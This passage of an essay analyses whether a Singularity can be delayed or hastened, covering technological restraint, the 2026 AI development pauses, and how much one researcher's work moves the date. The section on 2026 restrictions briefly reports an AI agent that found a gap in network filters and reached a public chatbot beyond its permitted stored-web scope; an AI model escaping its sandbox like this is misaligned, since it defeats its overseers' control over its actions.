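The growth equations treat the strength of the feedback as a property of technology, but it also depends on what people decide to build and when they decide to stop. Someone who calls a Singularity inevitable may mean that it will happen sooner or later, around a certain date, or by a particular route. If AI systems working on their own brought about a Singularity in 2090, Heylighen would have been right that one was coming but wrong about the date and the role of connected people. A twenty-year delay would count against a forecast date, but only a permanent halt would prevent a Singularity altogether.

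### Selection, competition and completion

Heylighen argues that the transition is inevitable because, other things being equal, competition favours whoever does more with less. He allows for setbacks, since trial and error produces failures and a change in the environment can make a good method useless. But he thinks the direction of change is clear over the longest periods.

Other things are often not equal, because voters, courts and regulators help determine which technologies succeed, and they can favour something other than productivity. The selection argument also doesn't establish how fast productivity will rise. An increase of a tenth of a percent a year would be consistent with it.

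The argument is weakest for the medium that people share, which is where the communication account most depends on it. Heylighen expects selection to improve this medium because everybody benefits from a better one, but a benefit that all competitors share gives none of them an advantage. Suppose ten companies use the same network, and one spends $2 million on an improvement worth $1 million to each of them. Together they gain a net $8 million, but the company that paid loses $1 million while each of its nine rivals gains $1 million. Selection then works against the company that paid, unless it can charge the others. The US government paid for much of the early internet and was not competing with its users.

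Vinge relied on competition more directly. He thought progress towards the Singularity would continue even if every government were in "deadly fear" of it. He argued that automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else got them first. He also expected competition to defeat safety rules, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals.

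This reasoning works well when the builder takes the gains and other people bear the harm, but it is less convincing when the builder is also in danger. Suppose a country gains 1 by building a superhuman machine safely and loses 10 if it loses control of the machine. If its rivals are holding back, building is worth the risk only when the chance of losing control is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. But if a rival is building anyway, the country faces much of the danger whatever it does, and may prefer to build one first. In that case the ban fails because countries distrust one another, and they might be able to keep it if they could check on one another.

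Vinge also drew confidence from there being four possible routes to superhuman minds. If each had a 50% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 94%. But three of them depend on better computer hardware, and if those three succeeded or failed together, the chance would fall to 75%.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more careful argument in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He proposes a "technological completion conjecture": unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In his view, neglecting a technology only postpones the capability, because people either reach it by another route or general progress makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

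Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried, or people might never develop the only technology that provides some capability. He doubts that difficulty could stop people permanently, since a long series of feasible steps takes more time but can still be completed. To remain permanently out of reach, a technology would have to resemble an enormously complex machine that fails if any part is wrong, and that nobody can build by trial and error or test piece by piece. Obstacles of this kind would also have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI.

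A permanent refusal to develop these technologies would have to cover every country and underground group, and last for tens of thousands of years. Even a ban with a 99% chance of lasting through each century has only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Bostrom adds that the means of enforcing it, such as worldwide surveillance or control over people's motives, might change human life as deeply as the forbidden technologies would.

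The conjecture is plausible, but it supports only the claim that certain capabilities will arrive eventually. Bostrom notes that people may obtain a capability and not use it. He also accepts that, if history ran again, there might be no Industrial Revolution but only "a slow and steady trickle of invention". If superhuman minds arrived after ten thousand years of slow progress, they would still bring a Singularity in Vinge's sense, but not in Kurzweil's, which requires rapid change.

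### Technologies that societies held back

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks people have been too quick to dismiss restraint. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argued that anyone who fears a machine that could destroy humanity should at least consider trying to stop people from building it. The group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for precedents in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists many it has not investigated, including human genetic engineering and chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer.

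Countries can give up a technology without giving up the capability it provides. They agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons worldwide, for example, but people kept their refrigerators because manufacturers found substitutes.

Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (AI Impacts, 2023) examines nuclear power. After the 1973 oil crisis, France committed itself to nuclear power without a public or parliamentary debate, and nuclear plants now supply about 70% of its electricity. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94% of voters rejected the plan in a 2011 referendum. Germany decided to phase out nuclear power that same year, after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

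The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators made new plants extremely expensive. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger estimates that, under better regulation, moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear power would save $16 billion and about 20,000 lives a year. Replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000 lives a year, but the financial saving would be marginal. In Germany, closing half the nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year to the power system's running costs and caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. Both countries were therefore refusing something valuable, though the American figures depend on what reactors would cost to build under different rules.

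Politics determined how much nuclear power each country used. But refusal in Italy did not stop construction in France, China or India, and no country lost the knowledge of how to build a reactor. Delay also changed the route to clean electricity. Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues that solar power and batteries have improved so much since 1980 that nuclear power can now play only a niche role. People got the capability by another route, which is roughly what Bostrom's conjecture predicts.

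Geoengineering is a better example of restraint because the restraint was worldwide. The most discussed method is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023), this would have direct costs of $1 billion to $10 billion a year and could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Until 2006, because of a taboo, researchers published only one or two papers a year on the subject. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments still met fierce opposition. According to the magazine Prospect, a Harvard project planned to release a little mineral dust from a site in Sweden, but it called off several flights because of protests and ended in 2024 after a decade of work.

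That restraint now looks fragile. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that people increasingly present geoengineering as an emergency remedy for climate change. A CleanTechnica article (2026) that strongly opposes the technology complains that private companies are pursuing it without any governance. Prospect notes that David Keith, who led the campaign for careful experiments, has never been allowed to release a gram of particles, while the entrepreneur Luke Iseman has already released some. Social pressure constrained the scientists who sought approval more than the founder who did not, much as Vinge would have expected.

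It is also unclear how much incentive anyone able to carry out geoengineering had to do so. A large country would gain about $10 billion a year after costs, which is at most about 1% of the benefit to the world. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create. The taboo on geoengineering also took hold while the field was tiny, but AI already has a large research community with careers invested in it. AI training may also be harder to detect than the construction of a nuclear plant, because a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine.

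Partial compliance may also achieve less with AI than with nuclear power. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a rule that most countries follow removes most of the problem. But if a single AI system could transform or endanger the whole world, a ban that stopped nine developers out of ten might only delay the outcome.

### Collapse, war and reactions to forecasts

A catastrophe could stop progress without anyone choosing to stop it. Bostrom points out that every past collapse of a society was local and that other societies carried on. He finds it hard to imagine a worldwide collapse that humanity would survive but never recover from. Even a plague that killed 95% of the world's population would leave about 400 million people, roughly as many as were alive in 1500, and they would inherit books, tools and much of modern science. A collapse short of extinction would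 therefore mainly delay the transition, though possibly by centuries.

The First World War slowed science by cutting researchers off from one another, while the Second World War sped up the development of the atomic bomb. A war could therefore delay a Singularity that depends on open communication, but bring forward one that depends on a large military project.

People may also change course because of the forecast, which is one way the adaptation Rocha describes could make a fitted curve wrong. Falling birth rates broke the population loop, although probably few parents were responding to von Foerster's equation. Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money. Vinge's argument can work the same way, because a government that believes a ban would only hand the technology to a rival has a reason to race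 to develop it, and its racing gives the rival the same reason.

Hyperbolic growth leaves little time to reconsider. In the earlier example of a hyperbola that becomes infinite in year 50, technology reaches ten times its starting level in year 45. A society that waits until then to act, and needs ten years to agree on a response, will be five years too late.

### How much of a delay lasts

A pause in work on one part of a technology may delay the whole by less than the length of the pause, because the other parts keep improving. Vinge expected software to be harder than hardware, so that the first superhuman machine would run on computers already much more powerful than a human brain. If so, unused computing power would build up during a pause in software research. Suppose that half of AI's yearly progress comes from more computing power and half from better software. If researchers stop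 improving software for a year while chip makers carry on, the researchers can use the extra computing power as soon as they restart, which recovers six months. They can also run more experiments with it, which may recover some of the other six.

The history of nuclear power suggests an effect in the opposite direction. AI Impacts reports that construction costs fell by a constant fraction with each doubling of capacity until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants and small design experiments, so engineers learned more slowly how to build cheaply and safely. Geoengineering stalled similarly, because its opponents cite a lack of evidence that only the experiments they oppose could supply. A company that cannot release an AI model also loses income that would have paid for chips and what it would have learned from users.

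How much of a delay remains after work resumes therefore depends on what was stopped. Time lost to a pause in training is the easiest to make up if chip production continues. Delays from limits on producing or using chips should last longer, because these limits prevent chips from accumulating.

### The restrictions of 2026

In 2026 a government and a leading company each interrupted work on the most advanced AI models.

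| Measure | Dates | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on two Anthropic models | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days | Release |
| OpenAI's first pause | Announced in August | Two weeks | One kind of training on its newest models |
| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Training, evaluation and use with tools |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Not in force | Nothing so far |

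The American order came from the Commerce Department, which used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the order as part of a de facto licensing system. Although the order restricted only release and not training, it poses a problem for Vinge's argument, because a government in fierce competition with China took its own country's best models off the market.

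OpenAI's pauses did interrupt research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August the company halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The September pause began after an AI agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI first stopped that training run and later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Most of this work was therefore paused for less than the full eleven days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the end of the pause to 1 October, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI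 training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company announced on 23 October that training and internal use had resumed.

These interruptions could have moved the date of a Singularity only slightly. By METR's measurements, the length of tasks AI can do doubled about every four and a half months between 2022 and early 2026. If all AI research worldwide had stopped for eleven days, that length would have been about 5% shorter than otherwise, and only one company actually stopped.

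The new safeguards may delay OpenAI more than the September pause did. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring system adds about a fifth to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If the company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth equals about three months of growth. Three months is the upper limit for the delay because the system covers only the riskiest work, and the delay doesn't grow from year to year.

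The pauses also gave mixed evidence on Vinge's claim about competition. OpenAI stopped without any promise from its rivals, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist hoped the whole industry would slow. Days later Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff about possibly coordinating a pause with other companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company can evidently hold back alone for a few weeks, but OpenAI's leaders did not want to do so for long.

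On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities, but still considered it imperative to keep building smarter AI. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The proposal sets no exact threshold and does not specify how a developer would pass the first check. Vinge thought the penalty for holding back would defeat any ban. Common rules would remove some of that penalty, but they would slow development at certain points without ending it.

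The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It had not become law by early December. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the Congress that meets in January 2027. Such a law would target the AI research feedback, not just particular models. But it would not bind developers in other countries unless their governments adopted similar laws, and a later Congress could repeal it.

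## How far one person's work can move the date

A government or a large company can interrupt AI research for weeks. Most people can only contribute their own work or withhold it. How much that moves the date of a Singularity depends on how large their contribution is and whether somebody else would have made it anyway.

### A model of one contribution

The model here is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the speed of progress depends only on the present level of technology, A, so that dA/dt = f(A). One person then makes a discovery that raises A by a small amount D. The world no longer needs the time it would have taken to get from A to A + D, which is about

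D/f(A)

The discovery removes only the first few of the small time steps that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds up. The rest take as long as before, so every later milestone arrives earlier by the same amount.

The lead in technology can become enormous, however. On the earlier hyperbola, which starts at 1 and becomes infinite in year 50, a discovery that raises A from 1 to 1.02 at the start saves slightly less than a year. With the discovery, A is 12.4 instead of 10 in year 45, and about 2,550 instead of 50 in year 49. Comparing only the levels in year 49 would show a roughly fiftyfold gain, but the world without the discovery reaches the same level slightly less than a year later.

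The same discovery saves less time if it comes later. In year 45, A is rising by 2 a year, so adding 0.02 saves less than four days.

The lead shrinks if outside factors such as population or computing power determine the rate of progress. Suppose progress is also proportional to research effort, and effort grows for reasons unrelated to A. A discovery then saves a fixed amount of work, and a larger research effort would have finished that work sooner. The lead halves each time effort doubles. If effort grows by 4% a year, a lead of one day falls to about 11 hours after 20 years. If effort doubles every year, it falls to less than a tenth of a second over the same period.

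Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) gives another reason why a lead might fade. A burst of progress in every domain should leave a lasting lead, but if only some domains move ahead, slower progress in the rest may hold them back. For example, a better way of training AI models may be unusable until there are chips that can run it.

Some contributions speed up everybody's work instead of adding one result. If everyone works faster by a small fraction e, the remaining time T falls to T/(1 + e), which saves about eT. Suppose 20 years remain and 100,000 researchers contribute equally. One more average researcher, working for the whole period, raises the total output by one part in 100,000 and saves about an hour and three-quarters, or slightly less allowing for the duplication effect. A tool that makes all of them 0.1% more productive has the same effect as adding 100 researchers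 and saves about a week.

Saving under two hours usually makes no difference, because nobody reschedules a large training run for so little time. But if runs start once a month, there is about one chance in 400 that the saving lets a team meet a start date it would otherwise have missed, and then it gains a whole month. The average gain is therefore still under two hours.

To bring the date forward by a day with a single contribution, a person would have to contribute as much as all 100,000 researchers do in a day, or about 274 years of an average researcher's work. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord thinks that advancing progress as a whole by a year might take something comparable to a year's work by everyone alive, and that even a very leveraged opportunity would probably gain "more like days than years".

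This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it covers social and moral progress as well as technology. A Singularity might depend on a few technical problems with far fewer people working on them, in which case each person would make more of a difference. If a neglected problem held up progress for two years and only 100 people were working on it, one more could shorten the delay by about a week.

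### What others would have done

These savings assume that nobody else would have done the work. A person's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. The table keeps the 20 years and 100,000 researchers but adds a substitute in each case.

| Change | Effect with no substitute | What a substitute does | Effect that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
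| An average researcher takes a job | 1.8 hours sooner | Someone 95% as productive would have taken it | 5 minutes sooner |
| A researcher worth 100 average ones takes a job | 7 days sooner | Someone 90% as productive would have taken it | 18 hours sooner |
| Someone builds the 0.1% tool | 7 days sooner | Someone else would have built it a year later | 9 hours sooner |
| A laboratory doing a fifth of all the work closes | 5 years later | Rivals take over its staff and computers after six months | 5 weeks later |

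The first two rows apply only if the candidate who misses out does no other useful research. If that person joins another laboratory and works just as well there, the field gains a whole researcher and the full saving applies. Replaceability therefore matters most where jobs or computing power are scarce and qualified people are plentiful.

A single discovery can lose nearly all of its effect in this way. Suppose technology grows by 2% a year and a discovery puts the world one week ahead. If somebody else would have made it a year later, only about three hours of that lead remain, because the first discoverer added only the extra progress that came from having it a year early.

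The result is very different if all other work has to stop until someone makes the discovery, because a year's wait then delays the Singularity by a full year. But many people have a reason to solve a problem that holds up a whole field, so the wait for the next discoverer is likely to be shorter.

Ord applies the same reasoning to improvements that seem to speed up progress permanently. If an improvement was going to happen anyway, the person who made it only brought it forward. He thinks this is probably true of agriculture, which began independently in at least five parts of the world.

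His example of an improvement that may have depended on particular people is the phonetic alphabet, which arose only once. This gives some support to the communication account, because the alphabet is a means of communication. But the alphabet spread to people who might otherwise have invented their own, so its single origin doesn't show that nobody else would have thought of it.

### Simultaneous discovery

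Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Without Bell, people would probably have had telephones at about the same time. When several people independently make the same discovery at about the same time, it suggests that each of them had little counterfactual effect.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 cases of the same invention or discovery being made independently by more than one person. They concluded that an invention doesn't depend on any single inventor once its preconditions are in place. Robert Merton later found 261 cases, and argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem.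 In *The discovery of the periodic table as a case of simultaneous discovery*, Scerri (2015) counts at least six people who discovered the periodic system over a period of years, and considers simultaneous discovery the norm.

Matt Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show only that simultaneous discovery is possible. Measuring how common it is also requires counting the discoveries that only one person made. He collected studies that come closer to doing this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten during a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists register almost every protein structure they work out, usually before publication. In 2.9% of cases, two or more teams had independently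 worked on closely related proteins.

Clancy then estimates that if a scientist dropped an idea, and the chance of someone else publishing it stayed at 2 to 3% a year, there would be a 54 to 67% chance that nobody published it within 20 years. By this estimate most scientists are hard to replace, at least for the particular papers they write.

The estimate assumes that the risk stays constant and, as Clancy points out, treats all ideas alike. Important problems attract more people. In the structural biology data, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that it goes unpublished for 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main course of science would be much the same without any one researcher, but the finer details could differ.

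Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) supports the claim about the trunk. Potter examined about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that other people had worked on the same thing in 105 cases. In 72 of those, at least two efforts succeeded or came close. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries. The rate of parallel effort showed no clear change over time and varied little between kinds of invention.

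Potter's broader count includes people who described a workable mechanism but never built it, such as Julius Lilienfeld, who filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, when he almost certainly couldn't have made one that worked. Establishing that two inventors were independent is also hard. Potter tried to leave out cases like that of Thomas Hancock, who developed a process for vulcanising rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

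Records of rediscovery are also biased in the other direction. Once an invention is public, other people have little reason to invent it again, so the records omit everyone who would have succeeded a few years later.

Isolated communities avoid that problem, since their members can't look up what the others have found. Clancy describes the mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the Cold War ended, he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. A large and able community can evidently miss a useful idea for decades. Yet the opening of Soviet mathematics had no obvious large effect on the number of mathematics papers or their citations, which suggests that few of the missing ideas had been slowing the whole field.

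Even the 10% figure for important ideas implies an average wait of ten years, which is long if a Singularity is 20 years away. How much the wait matters depends on what the idea does. For example, ten years without the 0.1% tool would delay the date by less than four days.

Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter doubts that this risk is large, since his list includes inventions that nobody recognised as important at first, and parallel effort is still common across the list. But he accepts that this evidence is weak because he didn't separate those inventions from the rest. If one person can move the date by years, they are more likely to do it through an obscure idea of this kind than by working on a problem that many others are already trying to solve.

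### When leading scientists die

A scientist's death shows more directly what their field does without them. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 leading academics who died prematurely and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and stayed down. According to MIT News, the loss appeared only several years after the death. If a star had 50 collaborators, a 6% fall would be like losing the output of three of them in addition to the star's own.

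The loss depended more on whether collaborators worked on similar ideas than on how close they were physically or socially. This suggests the collaborators had lost a source of ideas and not just a well-connected friend.

A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), covered the whole field, not only the star's collaborators. It examined 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It used the wording and subject keywords of papers to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently led research, and compared them with 31,142 subfields whose stars were still alive. It matched the stars by age and their papers by journal, year, number of authors and citations.

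| Papers in the subfield, excluding the star's own | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| By the star's collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| All | +5.2% |

The overall increase is small enough to be due to chance. Other scientists had been writing about 89% of the papers, so an 8.6% rise in their output added more papers than the 20.7% fall in the collaborators' output removed. Both changes built up gradually, and by the fifth year the other scientists' extra papers had fully offset the collaborators' decline.

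The newcomers also published about 38% more papers that ended up among the most-cited 1%, while their output of little-cited papers hardly changed. Most came from outside the subfield. They worked on its central topics but drew on different earlier research and seldom built on the star's work.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a star in the field. Stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals, since fewer than 1% of those who died sat on the panels that review grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. After a death, however, fewer outsiders entered the field when the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or journals.

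A leading scientist can therefore speed up some people's work and hold back others', and it is hard to tell whether the overall effect on the field is even positive. The newcomers might have done equally good work in the fields they left, in which case the subfield gained partly at the expense of those fields. The figures also leave out the papers the star would have written.

Most importantly, these scientists died at an average age of 61, after making the discoveries that made them famous, so the study measures what a field loses when a star's career ends early, not what it would have lost if the star had never become a scientist. It also covers only the life sciences, where researchers mostly work in small, fairly separate groups. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to fields with a different structure, and the largest AI companies are structured very differently.

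### One researcher and many agents

AI gives one person far more labour to direct. The clearest example is the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, but nobody had written the whole proof in a form that let a computer check every step until Anthropic's agents did so in August 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, which Anthropic published in November, describes dozens of agents working under one researcher.

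One researcher with agents overtook a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem that would have taken people years. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard already had funding to do the job by hand, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* dates the agents' work from 7 to 17 August. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Anthropic puts their output at about six billion tokens, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI's agents produced while solving the Navier–Stokes problem.

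But that researcher relied on other people's work. The proof closely follows Wiles's, so the agents were checking mathematics that people had already discovered. The agents also used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, credits to Tianyi Peng, Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. It divides a large proof into small tasks and records which theorems depend on which. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), early attempts without it failed because the agents lost track of these dependencies and repeated one another's work.

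Prove2Me is a real example of the kind of tool the model describes, and it worked by improving communication. Like Heylighen's shared medium, it let each agent find what others had finished and build on it. Its builders may have had more influence on the result than a typical researcher directing agents, because the agents had already failed without the platform. But other groups were working on ways to coordinate agents for the same purpose, so a substitute might have arrived soon anyway.

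Directing agents becomes harder when their tasks depend on one another. Anthropic asked several groups of agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours because the parts of a software project depend on each other in ways that change as the work goes on. Prove2Me's tasks were unusually easy to separate, since one agent can use a theorem's statement while another is still proving it. A person directing research that is harder to divide would probably gain less from adding agents.

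AI can also make the person in charge easier to replace. The Next Web reports that three researchers with personal Claude subscriptions formalised another well-known result, Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes, in three days. Weinhold, an economist at the London School of Economics, produced theorems with AI systems although she could not check the proofs herself. She contributed intuitions about how her economic model should behave, and the systems turned several of them into mathematical objects at the core of the proofs. Her ideas mattered, but she didn't need the years of training such work used to require. As more people become able to do a job, each of them makes less difference to whether it gets done, because someone else could do it instead.

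In the model, both changes could happen together. Suppose agents let one researcher do the work of 50. If nobody else has such agents, that researcher brings the date forward by about 88 hours instead of less than two. If all 100,000 researchers have them and nothing else slows the work, the remaining 20 years shrink to less than five months. Removing any one researcher would then delay the date by only about two minutes, because each is still one of 100,000 and there is much less time left to save.

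Computing power is harder to share than software, because two people can't use the same chip at full capacity at once. Someone who decides what thousands of agents work on could therefore keep a large influence even after everyone has access to good models. The OpenAI researchers who moved agents to the Navier–Stokes problem had this kind of influence, because other people with the same skills and the same agents could have chosen differently.

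## People who have tried to hasten or delay it

Few inventors have tried to speed up progress as a whole. The clearest example of one who did is Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, whose reasoning was much like the communication account. He wanted to improve the tools groups use to think together, then use those tools to build better ones.

### Engelbart's bootstrapping

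The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* traces Engelbart's plan to 1951, when he imagined people at display screens exploring a vast space of information. He turned the idea into a research programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962). He thought four things limited people's effectiveness, and that all four could be redesigned: their physical tools, the language and symbols they think in, their methods of working, and their training. He argued that a lack of intelligence was unlikely to be the limit. An improvement in one of the four would call for improvements in the others. A shared screen, for example, is of little use until its users agree on how to label and link what they write.

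He recommended starting with the quickest gains and using them to pursue harder ones. The first people to help would be computer programmers, partly because it is easy to check whether a program works, but mainly because the researchers were programmers themselves. Four to six of them would build tools for the programming their own research required, so each success would make them better at the next task. If they had no obvious gains after a year or so, they should bring in more formal scientific methods. Later, one team would keep improving the researchers' tools while another adapted them for everybody else.

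Engelbart called this strategy bootstrapping, and according to the Doug Engelbart Institute he considered it his most important achievement. In his later "ABC" version, A is an organisation's main work, B is the effort to improve A, and C is the effort to improve B.

Taken literally, the strategy leads to a finite-time singularity. Suppose a team spends a year on a tool that makes it 20% faster, and every later tool takes the same amount of work and helps as much. The second tool takes ten months, the third takes a little over eight, and the infinite series of tools takes six years in total. Engelbart's laboratory ran from the early 1960s until 1977, and its progress did not run away like this. Presumably later improvements took more work or helped less, and there were still limits on how fast his colleagues could read and think.

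He also expected groups to gain more than individuals. In a fictional conversation in the 1962 report, a researcher says that three people using the system together are more than three times as effective as one person using it alone, and perhaps ten times as effective as three people without it. In Jones's equation for research, the first comparison would put the duplication exponent a above its upper limit of 1. But Engelbart invented these figures to give readers a feeling for what might be possible.

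### The demonstration and its long wait

On 9 December 1968, Engelbart spent 90 minutes showing about a thousand computer specialists in San Francisco what his group had built. He moved a pointer with a mouse, edited text on a screen and followed links from one document to another. He also worked on a shared page with a colleague about 30 miles away, whose face appeared on the same screen. The demonstration proved that such a system could work, but it didn't test the hypothesis in his report that people who used it would solve hard problems better.

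Most people waited a long time for anything similar. The mouse reached a mass market with Apple's Macintosh in 1984, and the World Wide Web brought linked documents to the public in 1991. Engelbart and Ruilifson presented their work at a Stanford symposium in 1998 (*Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence*, 1999). The forecaster Paul Saffo introduced Engelbart there by saying that industry still hadn't worked out how to use his ideas from 30 years earlier. Knowledge Federation's *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart* reports that when Engelbart was asked in 2010 how many of his ideas had been put into practice, he answered half-jokingly "3.6%". He died in 2013 feeling that he had failed.

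Others were developing the separate parts of Engelbart's system at around the same time. The German company Telefunken was offering a mouse with a rolling ball a few weeks before his demonstration, apparently without knowing about his mouse. Ivan Sutherland's Sketchpad had let people draw on a screen in 1963, and Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", helped build a system for linked text at Brown University in 1967. Without Engelbart, the parts would probably have arrived within a few years of when they did. Nobody else seems to have combined them in a laboratory whose main purpose was to improve its own work, but that aspect of his work spread least.

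Cost explains much of the delay. In 1981 Xerox, which had hired several of Engelbart's colleagues, released an office computer with a mouse and windows, but each workstation cost about $16,000. Ordinary offices couldn't afford what Engelbart had shown in 1968 until chips became much cheaper, so he lost much of his lead. His system was also hard to learn. He believed people should train to use powerful tools, as they do for a musical instrument, but buyers preferred tools they could use at once.

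### Licklider's budget

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had similar aims and much more money. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported that he had tracked his working time and found that about 85% of his "thinking" went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. If computers had done all that work, he could have worked almost seven times as fast. He had studied only himself, but the result gave him a reason to expect large gains long before machines could think alone. He supposed that the partnership of people and computers might last 10 years or 500 before machines outdid it, and that those years should be the most creative in history.

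In October 1962, Licklider took charge of computing research at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). He paid for systems that let many people use one computer at the same time, supported Engelbart's group, and wrote to the researchers he funded about linking their machines into a network. He left in 1964, and one of his successors, Robert Taylor, started that network, the ARPANET, in 1966. In a 1968 article, Licklider and Taylor predicted that people would soon communicate "more effectively through a machine than face to face". The ARPANET's first message went from Los Angeles to Engelbart's institute in 1969.

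A funder can change what hundreds of people work on, which few researchers can do alone. But the money would otherwise have paid for something else, and networking had other advocates. Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain independently worked out how to send data across a network in small packets, and Davies's laboratory was building its own network.

Suppose, generously, that Engelbart and Licklider together brought interactive, networked computing forward by three years in the 1980s, and that it made researchers 10% more productive. They would then have saved about three and a half months of the world's research at its 1980s pace. If research effort has grown by 4% a year since, today's researchers would do the same work in about three weeks.

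### Singularitarians and accelerationists

Unlike the previous two men, Yudkowsky was aiming at a Singularity, and had been from the age of 17. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), he argued for reaching it as soon as possible because 150,000 people were dying every day. In 2000 he defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about. That year he also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, to speed up AI.

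His reason makes even tiny changes in the date look important. If a Singularity ended death on the day it arrived, bringing it forward by an hour and three-quarters, as an average researcher does in the earlier model, would save about 11,000 lives. The argument depends entirely on the outcome being good. Yudkowsky had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it, but in the early 2000s he decided this was a mistake, because a mind can be extremely capable at pursuing any goal. His institute turned to making AI safe, and in 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

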